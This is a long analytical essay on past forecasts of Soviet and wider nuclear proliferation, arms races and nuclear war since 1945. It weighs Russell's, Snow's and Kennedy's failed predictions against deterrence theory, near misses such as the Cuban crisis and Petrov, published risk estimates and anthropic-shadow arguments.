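People who accepted the argument disagreed about how much power a world authority needed. Four scientists at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that had produced uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, wrote to 154 prominent people, most of them American or British, to ask how to set up a world government. More than a hundred replied, according to the online magazine Inkstick. The four wanted every country to give up its army and its right to declare war, whereas Szilard's inspectors would have needed far less power.

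Opening a conference in Chicago in September 1945, Szilard told his colleagues that their assumptions would have to be a mixture of facts and guesses, and that he was afraid the guesses would predominate (Szilard 1945, *General Considerations Concerning the Atomic Bomb*).

### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

The first premise was soon tested, because many people had predicted when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, and it exploded its first on 29 August 1949. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collected most of the forecasts below.

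| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | about 1955 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably the later date |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 1947 |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | about 1951 |
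| Irving Langmuir, chemist | 1946 | possibly 1949 |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | not "for a long time to come" |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Groves knew more about the American project than anyone else, but in November 1945 he predicted that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, which was wrong by at least eleven years. That figure is from the Senate hearings that Gordin cites; Time printed it as 20 to 60 years. Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945 and thought highly of its scientists, got the year right. Gordin concludes that even the low estimates were too high, but he overlooks Langmuir's.

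Groves had reasons for his pessimism about Soviet industry. He knew that a secret trust he ran controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which most forecasters didn't know, and he doubted that a country wrecked by war could build a nuclear industry. Gordin finds that uranium and industry did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people searched for it, and Stalin was willing to impose almost any sacrifice on the population to get the bomb. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his project, although Mueller, in a book that lukeprog summarizes, doubts that they saved the Soviet Union much time.

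Many physicists gave lower estimates because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. They were closer to the truth partly by luck, because they paid less attention to the industrial problems. Not all physicists agreed. Oppenheimer called his own forecast "a bad guess" when a lawyer read it back to him in 1954.

Gordin also noticed that "five years" remained a popular estimate for the Soviet bomb from 1945 to 1949, even though the starting date kept moving. Some people meant five years until Soviet scientists understood the bomb, and others meant until a test or a usable stockpile. Because they were often answering different questions, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The CIA's forecast was more exact, and so easier to check. Less than a year before the first Soviet test, the CIA gave a probable date that was almost four years too late.

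### How many countries would follow

The first premise was right about the Soviet Union but much less accurate about other countries. Besides the Soviet Union, Seitz and Bethe considered France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Sweden and Switzerland studied building one for years and then gave up the idea, and Argentina never built one.

Later forecasters made the same mistake with higher numbers. According to Mueller's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Foreign Affairs), John F. Kennedy predicted during the 1960 presidential campaign that "ten, 15, or 20" countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election. In March 1963, as president, he told a press conference that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded.

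| Year | Kennedy's forecast | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | none | 9 |

The count includes Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb, and India from its first test in 1974. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

Kennedy's first forecast is hard to judge because "capability" is vague. Far more than nine countries could build a bomb if they decided to. Mueller thinks most of them have decided not to because nuclear weapons are expensive, difficult to make and likely to provoke other countries. He gives diplomacy less credit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which might otherwise have wanted their own. Lukeprog suspects that Mueller slightly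 underrates such measures.

The 1963 forecast was conditional, and Kennedy wanted to prevent what it predicted. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgment than the failure of the 1960 forecast, whose deadline passed before the treaty existed.

### Defense and the arms race

Ridenour's premise that no defense would work resembled Baldwin's claim about bombers, but had much stronger grounds. Britain could survive most bombers getting through in 1940 because each one could do only limited damage. If 100 aircraft each carry an atomic bomb and the defenders shoot down 90, the other ten may still destroy ten cities. Long-range missiles made defense even harder. Modern defenses can shoot down some missiles, but no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack.

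The physicist Edward Condon, another contributor, claimed more than the facts of 1946 supported. He worried about saboteurs and wrote that 20,000 tons of TNT could be "kept under the counter of a candy store", but the Hiroshima bomb was ten feet long and weighed 9,700 pounds. Engineers later made much smaller weapons, but nobody has used one for sabotage.

The prediction of an arms race was correct. The world's stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to roughly 70,000 in 1986, and the more powerful bombs Oppenheimer predicted arrived within six years. Urey went further and predicted that Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell. He was right that governments would become more secretive and hunt for spies, but the United States kept holding elections and changing presidents.

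### Russell's and Snow's deadlines

The fourth premise, that armed rivals eventually fight, is partly true. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025. Both sides had nuclear weapons each time, but they kept the fighting limited and did not use them. The argument required a nuclear war, and none has happened.

Einstein gave no date, so no period of peace could have refuted him. Russell's predictions were more specific. Within days of Hiroshima, he wrote in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) that a war in which both sides had such bombs would destroy every large city and leave small farming communities like those of the Dark Ages. In a radio talk of March 1947, reported in *Britain's Fate in Atomic War*, he said war was certain to recur without a central authority, and that it would be "extremely optimistic" to allow twenty years to prevent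 a worldwide disaster.

That October, in an Amsterdam lecture reported in *Europe’s Fate in New War*, he explained how such a war might start. Once the Soviet Union had a store of bombs, it would make demands in places such as China, Persia and Greece that the United States would resist. The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test, and Stalin had approved the invasion. But the two superpowers kept the war within Korea and its surroundings.

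Russell made his best-known forecast in "The Future of Mankind", an essay in a 1950 book. He wrote that, barring something "quite unforeseeable", the world would come to extinction, barbarism or a single government before the end of the century. He allowed that extinction might include "all life on our planet", not just human beings. Mueller dates the forecast to 1951, probably because of "The Future of Man", which the Bertrand Russell Society's *Online Books and Articles* lists in The Atlantic Monthly for March of that year.

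He said he did not know which of the three outcomes was most likely, but he was sure that the existing system of independent states "cannot possibly continue". When the century ended, there were about 190 independent states, eight of them with nuclear weapons, and none of the three had occurred.

The qualifier "unforeseeable" does not excuse the forecast's failure. UnHerd (2021) lists possible reasons for that failure, including mutual deterrence and people's tendency to muddle through, and asks whether muddling through was really unforeseeable in 1950. Deterrence was foreseeable, because writers had described it in print four years earlier.

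C. P. Snow set a shorter deadline in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1960. He said the world had to choose between the risks of restricting nuclear weapons and a "certainty" of disaster. Without an agreement, he said, China and several other countries would have a stock of bombs within six years, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He meant that they would go off through accident, folly or madness, not in tests. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, but the predicted spread to several other countries had not happened by 1966, and no bomb had gone off in the way he meant by the end of 1970. Crashes of American bombers in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion.

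Snow's forecast applied only if there was no agreement, so he is partly excused by the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the arms race that he thought would cause the explosions continued, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile roughly doubled in the 1960s.

He called his conclusion a statistical truth, and a simple calculation shows what it needed. If the chance of an explosion is the same every year,

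chance within n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ.

A 1 percent chance each year adds up to about 10 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a hundred. Snow's 99 percent certainty of an explosion within ten years requires a yearly chance of about 37 percent, and he offered no evidence for a figure that high. The calculation gives more support to Einstein's "inevitable", which had no deadline, since even a small yearly chance adds up to near certainty if it never falls. If it does fall, the total may stay low. For example, a chance that starts at 1 percent and halves every year never adds up to more than 2 percent.

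### Safety through mutual fear

In 1946 the political scientist Bernard Brodie of Yale University started from almost the same premises but reached a different conclusion. In *The Absolute Weapon*, a book he edited, he agreed that other countries would get the bomb and that no adequate defense existed. But he pointed out that the attacker would have no defense either, so if the victim's surviving bombs could destroy the attacker's cities, no victory would be worth the losses. Until then, he wrote, the military had existed chiefly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

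Retaliation did not have to be certain. For a government that weighs gains against losses, an attack makes sense only if

value of victory > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation.

If a leader thinks losing the country's cities would be fifty times as bad as victory would be good, any chance of retaliation above one in fifty is enough to rule out an attack. Brodie also saw that extra bombs add little once a country has enough to destroy its enemy's cities, so falling behind in an arms race need not be dangerous.

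The scientists thought the lack of defense made a surprise attack tempting, while Brodie thought it would deter one by making retaliation frightening. Who was right depended on whether the victim's weapons could survive the first strike. Brodie wanted the United States to disperse and protect its retaliatory forces, with some of them underground. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, warned that American bombers were still too vulnerable on their bases. From 1960 the navy put missiles on submarines, which were hard for an enemy to find.

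Bloch had also expected the prospect of ruin to keep the peace. The leaders of 1914 did not foresee that ruin, but later leaders could see it in photographs of Hiroshima.

Churchill slowly came to share Brodie's view. Langworth's *Churchill and the “Flying Peril,” 1913-1955* reprints his Zurich speech of September 1946, in which he warned that once several countries had the bomb, its use might end civilization and even "disintegrate the globe itself". By March 1955 the hydrogen bomb had changed his mind. He told Parliament that the Soviet Union, despite its size, was now nearly as vulnerable as crowded Britain, and that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". But he said deterrence did not cover lunatics, or dictators in Hitler's position at the end, who might no longer care what happened to their countries.

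"One world or none" left out a third outcome, in which rival states keep their nuclear weapons for decades without using them. Brodie and Churchill had described this outcome, and so did George Orwell in *Future of Socialism* (1947). One possibility he listed was that everybody would be too frightened to use the bomb. He called this the worst of all, because he expected two or three enormous tyrannies to divide the world, keep up a phony war and hold their people in permanent slavery. He was right that mutual fear could prevent nuclear war, but wrong about most of what he expected to accompany it.

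According to the Federation of American Scientists, *One World or None* pictured many wary powers in shifting alliances, as before 1914, and did not foresee two stable blocs. This helps explain why the book expected deterrence to be weak.

But Brodie's theory has not been proved either. Mueller argues that Soviet leaders never wanted a major war after their losses in the Second World War, so nuclear weapons had nothing to deter. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the Soviet bloc's military records, and George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing Soviet power. If Mueller is right, peace would have lasted without the bomb, which counts even more heavily against the fourth premise.

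Even a world government would not guarantee peace. The United States had a single government in 1861 and still fought a civil war. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr objected in 1949 that a government needs a community willing to obey it, and that the fear of war could not create one. Szilard's more modest plan for inspection has lasted better. The Federation of American Scientists calls it naive, in view of Iran and North Korea, but international inspectors now check civilian nuclear plants in most countries.

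### Threatening war to prevent it

Anyone who accepted the first four premises but thought governments would never agree on a world authority could conclude that it was better to fight early, or at least to threaten to. On this view, war was certain and would become more destructive as both sides armed. Urey listed an immediate attack as one of three possible policies, along with international control and doing nothing.

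In 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan, which included inspection and punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the talks at the United Nations produced no agreement. *Can We Have International Control of Atomic Energy?* (Szilard, 1950) says that by 1950 the American delegates just kept "playing their gramophone records".

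Russell had considered the use of force from the beginning. In his article of August 1945 he wrote that the United States could impose disarmament on everyone else while it alone had the bomb, and that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He expected respect for international justice to stop Washington from doing so. According to the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote to a friend on 1 September that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it.

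He came close to doing so within three years. In November 1947 he wrote to Einstein that the only hope of peace lay "in frightening Russia" (quoted in Hayhurst). In the letter *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) wrote that the countries that favored international control should form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined them and allowed inspection. Time quoted him in 1961 as saying in November 1948 that the West must either have a war with Russia "before she has the atom, and win it" or submit.

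Scholars disagree about what to call this. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, answers that he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent a war. The 1948 letter fits Blitz's description, but Russell also accepted what would follow if the threat failed. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," according to The Spectator (1996). He added that nobody should make such a threat without being ready to carry it out.

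Time also claimed that Russell changed sides shortly after the Soviet test of 1949, but the evidence points to a later date. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war. According to The Spectator, he changed his mind only after the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. By 1961 he was leading protests calling for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons.

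The case for an early war depends heavily on how certain the later one is. Suppose, for illustration, that an early war would kill 20 million people and a later one 60 million. Someone who is sure the later war will come thinks attacking now saves 40 million lives. Someone who gives it a 20 percent chance expects 12 million deaths from waiting and 20 million from attacking. Russell may also have been too confident that the early war would be short. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army was the largest in Europe.

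A few American officials agreed with him. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, gave a public speech proposing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and no American president adopted the policy.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock came from the same group of scientists. In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans had founded in Chicago, put a clock on its cover, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight mainly because that looked good on the page.

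The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hand until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a group of experts on nuclear weapons, other technologies and climate, now decides. Its members discuss the past year's events, consult the magazine's sponsors, who include several Nobel Prize winners, and agree on a time without using a formula. They usually announce it each January.

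The Clock therefore shows the board's opinion of how much danger the world is in and whether that danger is growing. It does not give a probability or a date, so no event could show that a setting was wrong. Settings from different periods are hard to compare because the board has counted climate change as well as nuclear war since 2007, and now also considers biological threats and artificial intelligence.

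The Doomsday Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests. It stayed at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, because the crisis was over before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists could react. It moved back to twelve minutes in 1963, after the treaty banning most nuclear tests, and stood at seventeen in 1991, when the Cold War was ending. In January 2026 the Bulletin's board set it at 85 seconds, the closest to midnight it has ever been.

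## What decades without nuclear war show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. By 2026, 81 years had passed, longer than Russell or Snow thought independent states could keep such weapons without disaster. This record is strong evidence against some forecasts but almost none against others.

### How much risk fits 81 years of peace

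If nuclear war has the same chance, p, of starting each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − p)⁸¹.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

A constant risk of 10 percent a year would almost certainly have led to nuclear war by now. At 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for this long would have been 1 in 64, and at 1 percent it would have been slightly under 50 percent. The chance is only about twice as high at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, so the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence for choosing between those two figures. The choice matters because a 1 percent annual risk implies a 63 percent chance of war over the next hundred years, while a 0.1 percent risk implies a 10 percent chance.

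A hypothetical example shows how far decades without nuclear war should change a forecaster's estimate. In 1945 she thinks yearly risks of nuclear war of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent are equally likely. In 2026 she multiplies the probability she gave each risk by its figure in the table, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent, which gives about 67, 32 and 1 percent. Her estimate of the chance of war in the next year has fallen from 2 percent to a little over 0.4 percent, which is still far from zero.

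The risk of nuclear war has almost certainly varied over time. Until 1949 only one country had the bomb. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman starts counting in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk in the 66 years from 1955, although it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such crisis will come.

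Very different levels of risk from year to year are consistent with 81 years without nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war was one in three in 1962 and 0.5 percent in each of the other 80 years, the chance of avoiding it throughout was about 45 percent, almost the same as with a steady 1 percent a year. The 81 years therefore limit how large the total risk could plausibly have been, but not the risk in any particular year.

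Counting past nuclear wars does not help estimate the yearly risk either, because the only one, the Second World War, happened when no other country could retaliate against the United States in kind. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) counts one nuclear war in 72 years, which would suggest a yearly rate of 1 in 72.

### Mueller's case that war was never close

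John Mueller thinks the forecasters overrated the danger from the start. In his Foreign Affairs essay, which the Cato Institute reposted, he adds two failed predictions to those of Russell and Snow. The strategist Herman Kahn doubted that humanity could survive decades of an unchecked arms race, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. Mueller concludes that either "we are the luckiest people in history" or people have overstated the risks. The table suggests a third possibility, that the yearly risk was 1 percent, which was high enough to justify the fear but low enough that people needed only ordinary luck to survive.

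His historical argument is stronger. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, an article of 1988, gives four reasons why there would have been no third world war even without the bomb:

- The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who remembered it would risk another.
- The only countries able to start a world war were the United States and the Soviet Union, which had won the last one and were fairly satisfied with what they held.
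- Soviet doctrine favored revolution and subversion over direct conquest.
- Leaders on both sides believed that a small war between them could easily grow into a ruinous one.

The second reason is a response to the objection that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller argues that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States would probably not have started another war in 1939. Germany and Japan wanted territory, and their early successes led them to expect short wars.

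Mueller also thinks American factories would have deterred Stalin without the bomb. During World War II the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks and over half a pound of food per soldier per day. If Soviet armies had overrun Western Europe, they would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the United States from building up its forces and wearing them down.

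This is good evidence that neither government wanted a major war, but weaker evidence about the chance of a war that neither wanted. Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried to avoid war in October 1962, but each had soldiers in the field whom he could not fully control. Scientific American's *The Risks of Nuclear Weapons* contrasts Mueller's view with that of the historian Alex Wellerstein, who thinks the crisis was "more dangerous than most people know now". Part of Wellerstein's argument is his estimate that a war would have killed tens of millions of people, which does not bear on how likely it was. Mueller's fourth reason is also hard to separate from the bomb, because after 1949 any leader who feared that a small war would grow had to consider that it might become nuclear.

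### Deterrence, treaties and crisis lines

One decision in the Cuban crisis illustrates this fear. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that did this, but Kennedy did not order the attack, which infuriated his generals. Hellman suggests that he did not want to kill Soviet soldiers and put Khrushchev under the same pressure to respond. Brodie's theory of deterrence predicts this kind of caution. But deterrence cannot remove the danger altogether because, as *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out, it works only if some risk of nuclear war remains.

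Some who gave the warnings also proposed ways to make war less likely. Szilard met Khrushchev in New York in October 1960 and suggested a direct line between Moscow and Washington. During the Cuban crisis two years later, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a teleprinter link. They used it to avoid misunderstandings during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

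Treaties probably did less to prevent war directly. The 1963 test ban protected people from fallout, but both superpowers kept building weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have mattered more by limiting the number of nuclear rivals. Nine nuclear countries make 36 possible pairs. Twenty, the number Kennedy feared, would have made 190, though most pairs would not have been enemies.

Accidents also led to safer weapons. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to a declassified report quoted in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, one low-voltage switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". In 1962 the United States began fitting electronic locks to nuclear weapons in Europe, and its engineers later designed bombs much less likely to explode by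 accident. Even Mueller concedes, in the essay that the Cato Institute reposted, that appreciating the danger eventually led to better strategy and safety practices.

The world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986, to about 12,000 warheads. James Lewis, who dismisses most predictions of technological doom in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, makes an exception for nuclear war and says that dismantling weapons has reduced the danger. Dismantling them has certainly reduced the number of people a war could kill. It is harder to say whether it has made war less likely, since a few hundred warheads are enough both to deter an attack and to start a war by mistake.

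Nobody has measured how much such precautions lower the risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median specialist thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 percent, and the median superforecaster said 15 percent. For six policies together, the median estimates were reductions of 50 and 42 percent. These are informed guesses about future measures, but they suggest that the hotline could have had a real effect without being the main reason for peace.

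If a warning leads governments to take precautions, and the precautions work, then the absence of disaster is no evidence that the warning was wrong. Anyone who uses this defense has to show both that the warning led to the precautions and that the precautions worked. The case for the hotline is fairly good, because a man who had warned of war proposed it and governments used it in a crisis. The defense does not help a forecaster who, like Russell, said that only world government would be enough.

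### The luck thesis and the near misses

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Benoît Pelopidas give luck a larger role in the absence of nuclear war. Pelopidas argues that people who credit every peaceful outcome to good management overestimate how much control leaders had. Former officials have said similar things. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, later attributed its peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck". The evidence for this view comes from near misses, and historians disagree about how close most of them came to nuclear war.

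On the day Anderson died, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 close to the blockade line around Cuba and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, which became widely known in 2002, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. Baum and colleagues cite a different version, in which Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman considers about 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would be used, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. If the second version is right, the chance was close to zero.

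The same day, U-2 pilot Chuck Maultsby lost his way over the Arctic and flew deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American fighters sent to protect him carried nuclear missiles, because the air force had replaced their ordinary ones during the alert, and only each pilot's discipline prevented their use. Maultsby left Soviet airspace before the two groups of fighters met. Historians do not dispute this flight, but nobody can know whether a pilot would have fired or how Moscow would have responded to a small nuclear explosion over Siberia.

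On 26 September 1983, at a tense point in the Cold War, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. UnHerd calls this the most disturbing explanation of Russell's mistaken forecast, because it would mean that he was almost right. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for ground radar, which would have found no missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have decided to launch based on a single system.

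Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model of the American system, in which an alarm had to pass through three conferences, and only the last included the president. If one alarm in ten got past each of the first two, and a president who received one had a 10 percent chance of ordering an attack, one alarm in a thousand would lead to war. These figures are invented, and all three probabilities would rise during a crisis. Petrov's alarm came in a tense year, but not during a confrontation like that of 1962.

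Even Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about the danger in 1962. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war "between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon recalled that he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of one. Estimates made at the time left out some of the most dangerous facts, because none of these men knew about the submarines' torpedoes or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Most of Kennedy's advisers had at first favored air strikes followed by such an invasion.

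The decades without nuclear war also limit how dangerous the near misses can have been on average. In a December 2021 conversation quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, the podcast host Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have put a 25 percent chance of war on many of them, until she noticed what this implied. Ten such incidents would leave only a 6 percent chance of peace. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of war, the chance of escaping them all would have been about 5 percent. At 1 percent each, it would have been 55 percent. Unless people have been extraordinarily lucky, most of the 60 must have been much less dangerous than they sound, though one or two could still have been as dangerous as Kennedy thought.

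### Published estimates

In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk of a war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Baum and colleagues set out his calculation as a chain:

yearly risk = rate of triggering events × chance that one becomes a major crisis × chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon × chance that this leads to full-scale war

Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He counted three triggering events in about fifty years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a major crisis. He assumed a chance between 10 and 50 percent for each of the last two steps. Multiplying the four numbers gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Baum and colleagues object that three events are a very small sample, since with slightly different luck there could have been none or six.

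Hellman now prefers a simpler argument. He thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is probably below 10 percent, because the world has survived too long for it to be higher. He also thinks it is probably above 0.1 percent. At that rate, the world could expect to last about a thousand years, but he doubts it could survive the fifteen or so crises like the Cuban missile crisis that would occur in that time. The midpoint between these limits on a logarithmic scale is 1 percent.

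Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If each of fifteen such crises had a 10 percent chance of causing nuclear war, the probability that at least one would do so is 79 percent. If Bundy was right and the chance was 1 percent, that probability is only 14 percent, and Hellman no longer has his reason for ruling out a risk below 0.1 percent a year. One crisis in 66 years gives an annual risk of between 0.5 and 0.8 percent at Kennedy's odds and 0.015 percent at Bundy's.

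Baum and colleagues gave no estimate. They identified 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start and sorted them into two groups. In one, a government knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and decides to strike first. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack is under way and thinks it is retaliating. The total risk is the sum of the two:

yearly risk = (rate of serious threats × chance that one provokes a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs in an attack × chance that one leads to a launch)

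They left the numbers blank because filling them in would have required "considerable guesswork". Experts disagreed even on how close the known incidents had come to war. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many had come quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had.

Williams and colleagues asked people to guess how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The respondents included 401 members of the American public. The table converts the median answers into yearly rates over about twenty years, for comparison with Hellman's.

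| Estimate | Chance by 2045 | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, full-scale war | about 18% | about 1% |
| American public | 10% | 0.5% |
| Specialists | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of twenty, yet all fit 81 years without nuclear war reasonably well. The middle half of the specialists' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. Those who gave high figures mentioned conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the weakening of arms control, while those who gave low figures pointed to deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945. Few treated the risk as constant. The median participant said fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it, and the median specialist thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it.

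Superforecasters earned their reputations on political questions that had answers within a year or so. Whether they are equally well calibrated on rare events decades away is unknown, and this forecast will hardly settle it. If 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, that would barely distinguish a 1 percent forecast from a 5 percent one, since the first gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 95. Similarly, in a 2005 survey of 79 security specialists, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years was 20 percent. No attack came, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because it implied an 80 percent chance of no attack.

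Researchers still disagree about whether such numbers are worth having. Susan D'Agostino asked several experts for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and they were divided. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) applies forecasting to the narrower question of how a conventional war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea might become nuclear. Forecasts about the early steps of such a war might be testable without a catastrophe.

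### Looking back as survivors

All these uses of the record may share a flaw. Only survivors can look back, so their record can never include a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this observation selection effect makes people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. Their argument mainly concerns natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

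In a thought experiment, 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of a huge eruption in some long period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Another 1,000 are safer, with a 10 percent chance of an eruption.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, life survives | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, life dies out | 450 | 90 |

Of the 550 dangerous planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. Estimating the risk from their histories gives about 9 percent, but the real risk is 50 percent, or 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and his colleagues get the same factor from the same probabilities.

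Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. A survivor does not know which kind of planet she lives on, and her survival is itself evidence that she lives on a safer one. If there is no eruption in her past, her observations match 900 safer planets and 500 dangerous ones in the table, so she should be 64 percent confident that hers is safer. An astronomer on Mars, who would have lived to see a fatal eruption on the survivor's planet, would also find none and use the same two numbers. In Thomas's view, the two have the same evidence about the risk and should reach the same conclusion, even though only the astronomer could have seen a different outcome.

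*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to make the point. A player chooses at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in a thousand. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence about which gun the player holds. This contradicts the view that nobody should ever be surprised to be alive, which implies that the player has learned nothing and might as well switch. One reader objected that survivors must calculate as if their survival were guaranteed, because they could not have observed anything else, but later withdrew the argument.

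The essay finds that the effect does appear if people regard themselves as a random sample of all observers living at the same stage of their planets' histories. It rejects this reference class as arbitrary, but someone who thinks it natural could still defend Ćirković and his colleagues. The roulette game seems the better guide because it tests a way of reasoning by what happens to people who follow it. *Anthropics made easy?* applies the same logic to the Cold War. Survival was more likely if the Cold War was safe than if it was dangerous, so survival is some evidence that it was safe.

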